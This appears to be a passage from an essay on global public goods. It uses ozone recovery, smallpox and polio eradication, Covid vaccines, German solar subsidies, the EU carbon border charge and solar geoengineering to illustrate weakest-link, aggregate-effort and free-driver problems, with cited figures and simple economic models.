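The main scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if countries keep their current policies. The World Meteorological Organization's summary, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, gives these dates and reports that ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

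The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. In 2026, an unusually strong ring of polar winds helped produce the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, which averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) quotes an estimate that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

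A gap in the treaty may slow the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty's limits exclude CFCs and similar gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) identifies these exempt uses as a continuing source of emissions. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that emissions from these uses and debris from spacecraft could together delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

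## Smallpox and polio: a cheap remedy that every country must apply

The campaign that eradicated smallpox cost about $300 million over 13 years. The United States was spending half that amount every year just to protect itself from the disease, so it could have paid for the whole campaign and still saved money. But eradication required stopping the virus in every country where it was spreading. That meant finding patients and vaccinating the people around them, village by village, which no foreign government could do without local help.

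### Why one infected country is enough

A disease can die out before everyone is immune. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one patient infects when nobody has immunity. If a share p of the population is immune, each patient infects only R₀(1 − p) others, and the disease fades away once that number is below one. The share that must be immune is therefore at least

1 − 1/R₀

For polio, R₀ is about 6, which gives a threshold of 83 percent. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, extends this to N countries. Eradication requires that

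min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ 1 − 1/R₀

Eradication is a weakest-link good because its success depends on the country with the lowest vaccination coverage. If every country but one immunises 95 percent of its people against polio and the last reaches only 60 percent, the virus survives there and travellers can carry it anywhere. The other countries then have to keep vaccinating, because each year's babies are born without protection.

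The United States was in this position in the 1960s. It had no smallpox, but it still carried out about 14 million vaccinations in 1968. Nine people died of complications. Protection cost the country $150 million that year, including lost working time and checks on travellers.

The last infected country may also have the least reason to eliminate the disease. Doing so would let every country stop vaccinating, but it considers only its own share of that benefit. The disease also harms it less than before, because its neighbours' success has made imported infections less likely. Barrett concludes that agreeing on a common goal will not always be enough, and that some eradication programmes need international enforcement. Ethiopia came close to this situation in 1975, when it was the only country where smallpox was still endemic and the local strain was mild and killed few people.

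### Who paid for smallpox eradication

The Soviet Union proposed the global eradication of smallpox in 1958. The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote, agreed the next year but provided hardly any money. In 1966 it considered a ten-year plan that would take $2.4 million a year from WHO's budget. The plan needed 58 votes and got 60, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), an interview with D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign.

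When the programme began in January 1967, smallpox was endemic in 31 countries and killed perhaps 1.5 to 2 million people a year. West and Central Africa had their last cases in 1970, and Brazil was clear by 1971. By the autumn of 1973 only India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Ethiopia remained. Pakistan stopped the disease in 1974, India, Bangladesh and Nepal in 1975, and Ethiopia in August 1976. But refugees from Ethiopia's civil war had taken the virus into Somalia, where the last natural outbreak occurred in October 1977.

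Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988), in *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history, give the main sums:

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| International contributions, 1967–1979 | 98 |
| Spending by the infected countries, 1967–1979 | about 200 |
| Cost of smallpox protection in the United States, 1968 | 150 |
| Cost of smallpox to the whole world, 1967 | more than 1,350 |

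The whole smallpox campaign cost about as much as the United States spent in two years protecting itself from the disease. The United States was the largest donor, and every 26 days it now saves as much as it contributed in total.

One country therefore had ample reason, by the cost test, to pay for everything. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts the world's benefits at more than 400 times the costs and notes that, in theory, donors should not have been tempted to free ride. In practice, money was always short. During the first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Fenner and colleagues offer two reasons. Governments respond more readily to people who are already ill than to people who might become ill, and an expensive failure to eradicate malaria had put some aid agencies off eradication.

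### What money could not buy

More money would have made the work easier, but the campaign also depended on governments that outsiders could not command. WHO could not force member states to keep their promises, so its staff relied on persuasion and sometimes went directly to heads of state when lower officials did nothing. Some governments hid cases. In Somalia, officials refused to report smallpox until it had become an epidemic.

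Smallpox could also return to a country that had eliminated it. Bangladesh stopped transmission in 1970, when it was still East Pakistan, but refugees returning after the war of independence brought the virus back in 1972. Smallpox also spread from South Africa into Botswana and caused an epidemic there. In Ethiopia, teams used local volunteers and helicopters to cover a huge area with few roads during a civil war.

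After the last case, countries still needed proof that smallpox was gone before they could safely stop vaccinating. WHO sent commissions of independent scientists to countries at least two years after their last known cases. Indonesia set a useful precedent by letting the commission go anywhere, see any records and question anyone. A rich state could have paid for such a visit, but only the host country could give access to its records. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

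### Finding cases and vaccinating around them

The original plan was to vaccinate nearly everyone. A better method emerged in eastern Nigeria, where the American doctor William Foege faced an outbreak before the main vaccine supplies had arrived. He radioed missionaries across the region, who sent runners to every village to ask about smallpox. A day later the team knew where the disease was. They used most of their vaccine in the infected villages and the rest in three places where people were likely to bring the virus. Emory University's *The smallpox chronicles* reports that the outbreak stopped within four weeks.

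Foege (2011), in *House on Fire*, compares this to pouring water on the burning house instead of on the houses nearby. The method became known as *ring vaccination*. Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, describes the steps:

1. **Search for patients.** Official reports picked up only about 5 percent of cases in Nigeria, so teams took pictures of the rash to markets and schools. Children between 8 and 12 usually knew which houses had smallpox.
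2. **Isolate each patient at home.** Many families had hidden sick relatives because they regarded the smallpox hospital as a death sentence.
3. **List the patient's contacts.** Most were relatives or other close companions, because the virus usually spread through long face-to-face contact.
4. **Vaccinate every contact.** Vaccination could still prevent the disease within about three days of exposure. Teams sometimes stayed overnight to catch people returning from distant fields.
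5. **Watch the contacts.** Patients became infectious only three or four days after the fever began, so there was time to isolate them.
6. **Vaccinate the contacts' contacts.** This second ring, often the whole village, guarded against a failed vaccination or a missed infection.

Eastern Nigeria stopped smallpox transmission in five months after vaccinating only 750,000 of its 12 million people. Mass vaccination was less reliable. In the Nigerian city of Abakaliki, a careful survey found that 88 percent of residents had effective protection, but 33 people still caught the disease in an outbreak soon afterwards. The threshold formula assumes that people mix evenly, but a city may contain groups in which far fewer people are immune.

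India needed a much larger effort because reports of cases passed through so many offices that they usually arrived too late. About 130,000 health workers periodically spent ten days searching the villages, and eventually every house. The government paid people a reward for reporting cases and raised it from 25 to 100 rupees as smallpox became rarer. India found its last case just over 18 months after the first search.

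Henderson thought that good vaccine mattered even more than the search method. In 1967 perhaps four-fifths of the vaccine intended for the programme was seriously substandard. WHO and several laboratories helped the countries' own producers improve it, and by 1973 all of it met the required standard. This vaccine survived a month at 37°C, and vaccinators needed only 15 minutes of training to use a new forked needle. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up a system for tracing outbreaks. Rich countries could supply much of this equipment, but people in each infected country still had to use it.

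### Why polio has taken longer

In 1988 the World Health Assembly decided to eradicate polio too, and originally set a deadline of 2000. Henderson was sceptical because polio lacks most of the features that had helped against smallpox.

| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of infection | A distinctive rash | Often none |
| Diagnosis | By sight | In a laboratory |
| Doses needed | One | Several |
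| Vaccine in hot weather | Keeps without refrigeration | Spoils easily |

Vaccinators cannot protect the people around an infected patient if nobody has noticed the infection. Wild poliovirus once circulated undetected in Sudan for up to five years. Poor countries also had less reason to make polio a priority, since most of them had at least 20 more serious health problems. As with smallpox, the countries that most wanted eradication depended on others to do most of the work.

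Wild polio is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The world recorded six cases in 2021 and 99 in 2024, according to Rotary's *Polio Position 07 October 2025* (2025). Afghanistan had 42 cases by 23 October 2026, twice its total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Herriman's *Polio* (2026) put the figure at 50 two weeks later. Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025 and had reported 11 by the end of November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026).

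Neither Afghanistan nor Pakistan can eliminate polio alone. Afghan officials attribute their country's rise in cases to refugees returning from Pakistan, while the viruses from three recent cases in Pakistan's Khyber district are genetically linked to Afghanistan. The two governments planned simultaneous vaccination campaigns for December, and Pakistan's was meant to reach more than 45 million children.

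### Outbreaks that start with the vaccine

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children can pass on. This helps in crowded places, where it immunises some children the vaccinators missed. But where many children lack immunity, the weakened virus can keep spreading until it regains the ability to paralyse.

WHO (2026) counted 448 cases of paralysis from the most common type of vaccine-derived virus in 2024, 227 in 2025 and 65 in 2026 up to late July. Paul (2026) reports that polio detections in Africa fell by a third in 2026, and that health workers vaccinated 142 million children in 17 countries. The outbreaks have not ended, though. In one week in late November, GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) listed new findings of vaccine-derived virus in Kenya, Somalia, South Sudan and Uganda.

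The injected polio vaccine contains killed virus and cannot start an outbreak. In 2013 it cost at least 20 times as much per dose as the oral vaccine, and it requires syringes and more staff. It does not spread from child to child, so it does not immunize children whom vaccinators never reach. Countries therefore have to keep using the oral vaccine in many places and respond to the outbreaks it causes.

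### Funding cuts and the American withdrawal from WHO

Adjusted for inflation, the whole smallpox campaign cost roughly $2 billion. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO and the Gates Foundation, budgeted almost as much for 2025 and 2026 alone. Its 2026 budget is $786 million, down from $1.1 billion in 2025, according to Devex's *Global polio coalition braces for 30% budget cut*. It also expected a $1.7 billion shortfall in funding for its 2022–2029 strategy.

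Geo News' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* attributes most of the shortfall to cuts in foreign aid led by the United States, which was also leaving WHO. Germany and Britain had made cuts too. Leaving WHO did not automatically end American funding for polio work, and Devex reported in late 2025 that this funding had so far held steady. But a country outside WHO has no vote in the assembly that sets the eradication goal, even if it remains a large donor.

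The GPEI responded by reducing support in areas where it considered the risk lower. This is reasonable with less money, but an area that loses vaccinators can become the next weak link. The 2026 case counts are a poor measure of the damage so far. Cases rose in Afghanistan, where refugees could also explain the increase, and fell in Pakistan and much of Africa. Weaker surveillance could also mean that some cases go uncounted. *The challenging concept of eradication* (Caplan and Mamo, 2024) warns that such long and complex campaigns can weaken the commitment of funders and governments.

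### Covid-19: a few discoverers, many distributors

Discovering a vaccine is a different problem from delivering it, just as finding a software flaw is different from getting every user to install the fix. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in one English town in 1796, and although the whole world could copy his success, smallpox lasted another 181 years.

Discovering a Covid-19 vaccine took less than a year. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by December Britain and the United States had authorised a vaccine from the German company BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer. A handful of other developers also succeeded. Discovery was a best-shot problem, but several attempts were worthwhile because nobody knew which would work. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, abandoned both its candidates in January 2021.

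Production and distribution involved many more countries. AstraZeneca licensed the vaccine it had developed with Oxford University to the Serum Institute of India, which was meant to supply many of the doses for COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back exports and COVAX fell far behind schedule. Rich countries had already bought most of the early supply. By the end of 2021, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

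*The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic article from the pandemic's first year, argues that an outbreak anywhere puts all other countries at risk. Vaccines made this less true. They protected people well against severe illness even when their neighbours were unprotected, so a country could gain a great deal from its own campaign whatever the slowest country did. But they did not block infection well enough to eradicate the virus, so no amount of help abroad would have let rich countries stop vaccinating at home. This gave rich countries a weaker financial reason to help the last country than they had with smallpox.

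## German solar subsidies: one state's spending lowers the cost for others

In 2000 Germany began paying owners of solar panels more than three times the household price for their electricity. This was a very expensive way to cut Germany's own emissions. But the subsidy helped make panels cheap, and other countries later bought them in huge numbers, though no treaty required it.

### Why one country's cuts change little

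Emissions cuts are an aggregate-effort good, and in 2000 Germany produced only about 3.5 percent of the world's carbon dioxide (CO₂) from fossil fuels. If Germany had stopped emitting completely, rising emissions elsewhere would have brought the world total back to its old level within three years.

By the cost test, a country of Germany's size has little reason to cut emissions alone. If a tonne of CO₂ does $100 of damage worldwide and Germany suffers 5 percent of it, roughly its share of world output at the time, each tonne Germany cuts saves it $5. On self-interest alone, it should refuse any cut that costs more than $5 a tonne, although the world would gain from every cut that costs less than $100.

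### When a good example backfires

A country that cuts more than its own interest requires may also cause others to cut less. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, analysed this with a model of two countries. In a simplified version, let q₁ and q₂ be the two countries' cuts. One more unit of cuts is worth a − b(q₁ + q₂) to country 2 and costs it kq₂. Here b measures how quickly further cuts lose value as the total grows, and k measures how quickly they become expensive. Country 2 keeps cutting until the value equals the cost:

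q₂ = (a − bq₁) / (b + k)

With a = 30 and b = k = 1, each country cuts 10 units if both are selfish. If country 1 unselfishly raises its cut to 16, country 2 lowers its own to 7, so country 1's six extra units of cuts reduce world emissions by only three.

A unilateral cut can even raise world emissions if the two countries would otherwise have negotiated an agreement. Suppose each can make a cut that costs it $6 billion and brings each country $4 billion in benefits. Neither will cut alone, since it would lose $2 billion. If both cut, each gets $8 billion in benefits for $6 billion, a net gain of $2 billion, so they have reason to sign a treaty. But suppose country 1 announces that it will cut whatever happens. Country 2 then gains $4 billion if it does nothing and only $2 billion if it also cuts, so it does nothing. The world gets one cut instead of two because country 1 didn't make its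 cut conditional on country 2's.

This result depends on a treaty having been within reach and on country 1 having nothing else to offer. If the talks were unlikely to produce a treaty, country 1 loses little by starting early. The first effect is also probably weak for climate change. Warming depends on CO₂ that has built up over many decades, so one country's extra cuts barely change the harm done by the next tonne emitted. This means that b in the formula is close to zero and country 2 hardly reacts.

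### Carbon leakage

Markets give other countries a stronger reason to emit more. Steelmakers can avoid a carbon tax by moving production abroad, just as CFC producers could have moved to countries outside the ozone treaty. Fuel prices cause a second kind of leakage. When Germany burns less coal and gas, these fuels become slightly cheaper, so other countries burn more.

Economists usually estimate leakage by simulating the world economy with and without a climate policy. Most results for large countries or groups of countries lie between 5 and 25 percent, with an average of about 14 percent.

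Leakage can be much higher for small countries. In *Carbon leakage in a small open economy*, Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart (2020) estimate that a Danish economy-wide carbon tax would have a leakage rate of about 70 percent. Denmark trades a great deal for its size, and it belongs to the EU's carbon market, where a power station in another country may use an allowance that a Danish one doesn't.

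There is less evidence from policies already in force. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, lists studies that found leakage through electricity trade between American states and through companies moving their investment out of the EU's carbon market. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, estimated leakage from recorded changes in energy prices instead of a simulation, and describe the rate as still very uncertain. But even by the higher estimates for large economies, leakage offsets less than half of the emissions cut. A country's small share of world emissions limits its effect far more than leakage does.

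### The feed-in tariff

Germany's Renewable Energy Act took effect in April 2000. It set a *feed-in tariff*, a guaranteed price for each unit of renewable electricity supplied to the grid. Owners of new solar panels were guaranteed about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. Households at the time paid about 14 cents for their electricity. Grid companies had to buy the solar power, and they passed the extra cost on to their customers. The guarantee made panels a safe investment for a farmer with a barn roof. The guaranteed price for new installations fell to under 20 cents for a small roof by mid-2012.

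Germany's solar capacity grew from about 0.1 gigawatts at the end of 2000 to about 34 gigawatts at the end of 2012, a third of the world's total. The fastest growth came after 2008, when capacity rose more than sixfold in five years, according to Clean Energy Wire. In 2009 Germany installed about half of the world's new panels.

By the mid-2010s, payments to solar owners came to roughly €10 billion a year. The surcharge for all renewable power, including wind and biomass, peaked at 6.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017, or about €240 a year for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Germany exempted much of its heavy industry to keep factories from moving abroad, which left households and smaller firms with more of the bill. The government abolished the surcharge in 2022, and taxpayers now cover the cost.

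The early tariff was an expensive way to cut German emissions. If each kilowatt-hour of solar power replaced 0.7 kilograms of CO₂ from fossil fuels, avoiding one tonne cost nearly €700. In 2006 the *Economist* complained that Germany was attracting panels that would have been more useful in sunnier countries. German demand had also exceeded what factories could supply, which pushed panel prices up. *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (2016), from the blog Energy Transition, which supports the policy, acknowledges this price rise but argues that the same purchases gave manufacturers a reason to build the capacity that later brought prices down.

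Polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, followed this pattern. Solar manufacturers had long relied on material that computer chip makers rejected. Around 2006 the solar industry's demand overtook the chip industry's, and the price surged. Suppliers then built new plants, and the price fell below its earlier level.

### Learning rates

A *learning rate* is the percentage by which a product's cost falls each time the total amount ever produced doubles. For solar panels it has been about 20 percent since the 1970s, according to *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). If panels cost $4 per watt when the world has installed 1 gigawatt, they cost $3.20 at 2 gigawatts, $2.56 at 4 and about $2.05 at 8. The first 20 percent reduction takes one extra gigawatt and the third takes four, so the earliest buyers lower the cost most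 per panel.

We can use the same numbers to estimate the cost of making solar power competitive. Suppose buyers need no subsidy once panels cost $1 per watt. Panels reach that price after a little over six doublings, at about 74 gigawatts. If somebody pays the cost above $1 per watt on every panel until then, the total subsidy is about $30 billion. After that, everyone can buy at the lower price, including countries that paid nothing.

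The record fits this rule well at first. World solar capacity doubled six times between 2001 and 2012, from about 1.6 gigawatts to about 100. At a 20 percent learning rate, a panel that cost $4.08 per watt in 2001 would cost $1.07 in 2012, and Kavlak and colleagues put the actual cost at $1.08. Prices then fell much faster than the rule implies. By the end of 2024, more than 2,000 gigawatts had been installed, for which the rule gives a cost of about 40 cents per watt. Panels sold for around 10 cents, partly because there were too many factories and some were selling at a loss.

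A learning rate describes how costs fall without explaining why. To find the causes, Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation for the cost of a panel and calculated how much of the fall in cost came from each change in its design or manufacture. The table gives each change's share. A wafer is the thin slice of silicon used to make a solar cell.

| Change | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| More electricity from the same sunlight | 24% | 12% |
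| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer defective products | 7% | 7% |
| Other | −5% | 4% |

Factory size mattered most in the second period, and Germany was the leading buyer for much of it. A typical factory made 13 megawatts of panels a year in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012. Manufacturers are unlikely to have built such large plants without expecting to sell the panels.

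### How much credit belongs to Germany

Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59 percent of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012 to public and private research, 22 percent to economies of scale and 7 percent to workers and managers improving through practice. Policies that created demand also encouraged companies to do research. If companies did half of the research, such policies account for about 60 percent of the fall. Even if company research achieved nothing, they account for roughly a third. These figures cover every country's policies, not just Germany's, and the cost of panels had already fallen from $29 to $4 per watt by 2001, when the German tariff had barely begun.

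Germany's contribution looks modest when estimated from the learning rate alone. Without its 34 gigawatts, the world would have had about 66 gigawatts in 2012, and panels would have cost about $1.23 per watt instead of $1.08. At the market's growth rate, the price would have reached $1.08 about a year later. This estimate assumes that other countries would have bought just as many panels at the higher price, and that none of them introduced a feed-in tariff because Germany had.

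In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) dropped the assumption about price by modelling how 15 large manufacturers and their customers responded to subsidies between 2010 and 2015. German subsidies led manufacturers to invest more in better panels, which lowered prices everywhere. Buyers outside Germany bought 86 percent of the additional panels sold because of this innovation.

The size of the benefit is much less certain than the 86 percent figure for where it went. The model directly tracks only improvements in how efficiently panels convert sunlight, which explain between 3 and 32 percent of the fall in production costs. If only those improvements are counted, innovation adds about 4 percent to the estimated benefits of all countries' subsidies. If subsidies sped up every other kind of cost reduction equally, innovation would more than double the estimated benefits. Gerarden prefers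 the larger estimate but calls it "somewhat speculative". The model also begins in 2010, so it misses the years when German buyers had the greatest influence.

Chinese companies made about two-thirds of the world's panels in those years, with help from their own government. Van Reenen reports in *Ray of Hope?* that Chinese cities that subsidised solar production and research gained more patents, higher productivity and larger exports. Subsidies for buying panels did less for a city's own industry, because buyers could get their panels elsewhere. The same happened in Germany, where cheaper Chinese panels drove many manufacturers out of business, including Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, which filed for insolvency in 2012. The competition may also have reduced innovation, as Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025) found in *The Power of Industrial Policy*, a preliminary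 study of patents.

German demand probably brought cheap solar power forward by at least a year, and perhaps by several. It could not have done so without decades of earlier research, and Chinese factories responded to the demand by making solar panels much cheaper.

### When others act for their own benefit

In Hoel's model, country 1 can change only its own emissions, and when it cuts more, country 2 cuts less. Germany's purchases also lowered other countries' cost of cutting emissions, which is k in the formula. In the earlier example, country 2 went from cutting 10 units to cutting 7 when country 1 did more. If country 1's spending also lowers k from 1 to 0.25, country 2 cuts 11.2 units, more than its original 10.

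Nobody has to persuade country 2 to do this. An island that generates electricity from imported diesel for 25 cents per kilowatt-hour saves money once solar power costs 24 cents, whether or not its government cares about the climate. In a country with cheap coal, the price of solar has to fall further before switching saves money. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, half as much as Germany had installed by 2012, largely because households and firms wanted to avoid expensive grid electricity. China installed more than 300 gigawatts in 2025.

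Some state or firm still had to pay first, and Germany's share of the climate benefit was too small to justify the cost. Germany paid partly because its government hoped to build a new industry and replace nuclear power, and because many voters supported renewable energy for its own sake. Few states will spend this much on a technology when most of the benefit goes to other countries.

Others also need their own reason to adopt the result, whether it is a solar panel or a safety method that an AI developer hopes its rivals will use. For example, equipment that captures CO₂ from a cement works may get cheaper as companies buy more of it, but it always adds to the cost of cement, so no company will install it without a subsidy, a carbon price or a legal requirement.

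Cheap solar power has not ended the growth in emissions. Fossil fuels released about 38 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2025, a record and about 50% more than in 2000. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use directly, and solar panels produce none at night. Much new solar power has met rising demand instead of replacing coal. Existing coal plants may also keep running after solar becomes the cheapest kind of new plant, because their owners have already paid to build them.

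### The EU's border carbon charge

Steel and cement makers have no equally cheap replacement for fossil fuels, so a state that makes them pay for their emissions still faces leakage. The European Union responded with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which charges importers for the CO₂ released in making iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The charges began to apply on 1 January 2026.

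Importers must buy certificates at a price that follows the EU carbon market. The price for the first quarter of 2026 was €75.36 per tonne of CO₂, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2026). At the full rate, an importer would pay about €151 on a tonne of steel whose production released two tonnes of CO₂. If the country where the steel was made had already charged €30 per tonne of CO₂, the importer could deduct €60. A foreign government can therefore collect some of the money itself by introducing a carbon price. For now, importers pay on only part of the emissions because EU producers still receive many free allowances. The full charge applies from 2034, when those allowances end for the goods it covers.

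In simulations, border charges reduce average leakage from about 14 percent to about 6 percent. They do little to reduce leakage through fuel prices, because they don't stop other countries from burning the coal and gas that Europe leaves unused. Exporters can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which reduces the charges they pay but not their emissions.

Companies can also avoid the charge by turning foreign steel into simple parts before shipping it. On 1 December 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to cover 417 more products from 2028 (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*), but they still have to adopt the agreement formally. The agreement would allow a temporary exemption if import prices stayed 62 percent above their five-year average for six months. The Centre for European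 Reform's *Where extending the EU’s carbon border adjustment mechanism does* warns that covering finished goods could turn a measure against leakage into protection for European industry.

Evidence suggests, but does not prove, that other states have responded to the EU charge. A European Commission review found that the charge had encouraged more countries to pursue carbon pricing, according to Carbon Pulse's *Seven takeaways from the EU Commission’s review of CBAM’s two-year transition* (2025), but the Commission was judging its own policy. Brazil passed a law to create a carbon market in 2024, and Turkey did so in 2025. China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The EU charge covers exports of all three products, but China had planned to add more industries long before the EU adopted it.

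India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed its carbon border charge without their agreement, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). The dispute intensified at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, and Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) expected more conflict at the next conference, in Turkey. The charge is milder than the ozone treaty's trade bans, since other countries can still sell to Europe if they pay. It also gives them less reason to cut emissions, because it doesn't cover the steel and cement they use at home.

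## Solar geoengineering by a single state

Reflecting a little more sunlight back into space could cool the Earth for a small fraction of what it costs to cut emissions. One large state could pay for this alone, but it would change temperatures in every other country too, including those that wanted less cooling or none. The difficulty may therefore be stopping the most eager country, rather than getting enough countries to act, as it is with emissions.

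### How aerosol injection works

The most studied method is *stratospheric aerosol injection*. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, in the stratosphere, where the gas turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that reflect sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by 0.2 to 0.6°C in the year after it erupted in 1991, according to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026).

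The release height matters because rain soon washes particles out of the lower atmosphere. The stratosphere is too dry for rain, so particles there stay up for one to two years while winds spread them around the world. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* estimates that 1°C of cooling would take about 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Aircraft would have to keep releasing it for as long as anyone wanted the cooling.

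They would also need to fly on both sides of the equator. Cooling only one hemisphere would push the tropical rain belt towards the other, and tropical countries on the cooler side could lose much of their rain.

Aerosols offset warming without removing its cause, so carbon dioxide would keep building up and making the oceans more acidic. In climate models that use aerosols to hold the temperature steady while carbon dioxide rises, average rainfall decreases. The aerosols could also damage the ozone layer.

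Stopping a programme suddenly would be dangerous. Suppose it has been offsetting 1°C of warming. If the flights end, the greenhouse gases remain, but the cooling effect disappears within one to three years, according to *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026). Even if the temperature took ten years to rise by that 1°C, it would rise more than four times as fast as it does now, leaving farmers and wildlife little time to adapt. This rapid warming is known as *termination shock*. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* describes a buffer of several months after a stop. Another state could restart the flights in that time, but only if it already had suitable aircraft.

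### What it would cost

Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, asked aircraft makers what kind of plane could deliver aerosols to the stratosphere. No existing plane could carry a heavy load to 20 kilometres, so Smith and Wagner sketched a new one, about as heavy as a large single-aisle airliner but with twice the wing area and four engines. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulphur and burn it on board, producing twice that weight of sulphur dioxide.

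One proposed programme would aim to halve the rate of warming. It would start with 8 aircraft making about 4,000 flights a year and grow to 95 aircraft making 60,000 flights in year 15. It would cost an average of $2.25 billion a year, plus about $3.5 billion beforehand to develop the aircraft and prepare to start. This often-quoted price covers only a modest start, with 0.3°C of cooling by year 15.

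Later estimates cover larger programmes. In *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020), Smith estimated a cost of about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. Physics World gives $43 billion a year to maintain 1°C of cooling with the 2018 aircraft design. *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection* warns that early figures were too optimistic, and finds that a larger programme could cost $100 billion a year. Yahav and colleagues, most of whom work for Stardust, a company developing particles for this purpose, also estimate about $100 billion a year for a programme with 2,000 aircraft.

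The table puts these figures on a common scale, using Smith and Wagner's assumption that blocking one watt of sunlight per square metre cools the Earth by 0.8°C.

| Estimate | Cooling | Cost per year | Cost per degree per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Wagner, year 15 | 0.3°C | $4 billion | $14 billion |
| Smith (2020) | 1°C | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Physics World | 1°C | $43 billion | $43 billion |
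| Yahav and colleagues | about 2°C | $100 billion | about $50 billion |
| *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection*, high case | about 1.6°C | $100 billion | about $60 billion |

Cutting emissions would cost far more than aerosol flights. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) quotes an International Energy Agency estimate of $4 trillion a year for 30 years to bring global net emissions to zero, which is 40 times the highest annual figure in the table. This comparison overstates the advantage of aerosols, because much of the $4 trillion would buy power stations and vehicles that people need anyway, and the spending would deal with the cause of warming. Aerosol flights would have to continue for as long as the carbon dioxide stayed in the air. About 70 percent of the peak increase in carbon dioxide would remain a century after emissions stopped, and about 40 percent after a thousand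 years.

Suppose that 1°C of cooling is worth 1 percent of a country's annual output. If that cooling cost $18 billion a year, it would pay for itself in any economy larger than $1.8 trillion, and roughly a dozen economies are that large. If it cost $60 billion a year, which is a high estimate, only the United States and China would gain by paying for it alone.

### The free driver

An actor can have too much cooling as well as too little, unlike protection from an asteroid. The economist Martin Weitzman built a model around this difference. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015), each country i has a preferred amount of cooling, xᵢ. Cooling costs nothing, and any country can add to it but nobody can take it away. The country that wants the most keeps adding until it is satisfied, so the amount everyone gets is

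y = max xᵢ

Weitzman calls the country that sets this level the dominant free driver. Every other country gets more cooling than it wants.

Suppose country A wants no cooling, B wants 0.5°C and C wants 1.5°C. Suppose also that each country's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

| Cooling | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
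|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, C's choice | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.25 |
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.67°C, the average wish | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1.17 |

Letting C decide is worse than having no cooling at all, and the average is much better than either. This ranking depends on how much cooling C wants. If C wanted less than 1°C, letting it decide would be better than a complete ban on cooling, because B would gain more from some cooling than it lost from the excess.

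A and B could also pay C to hold back. Moving from C's choice to the average reduces their combined losses by about 2.78 and raises C's by only 0.69, so a payment between those amounts could leave all three better off. But C would then have a reason to exaggerate how much cooling it wanted.

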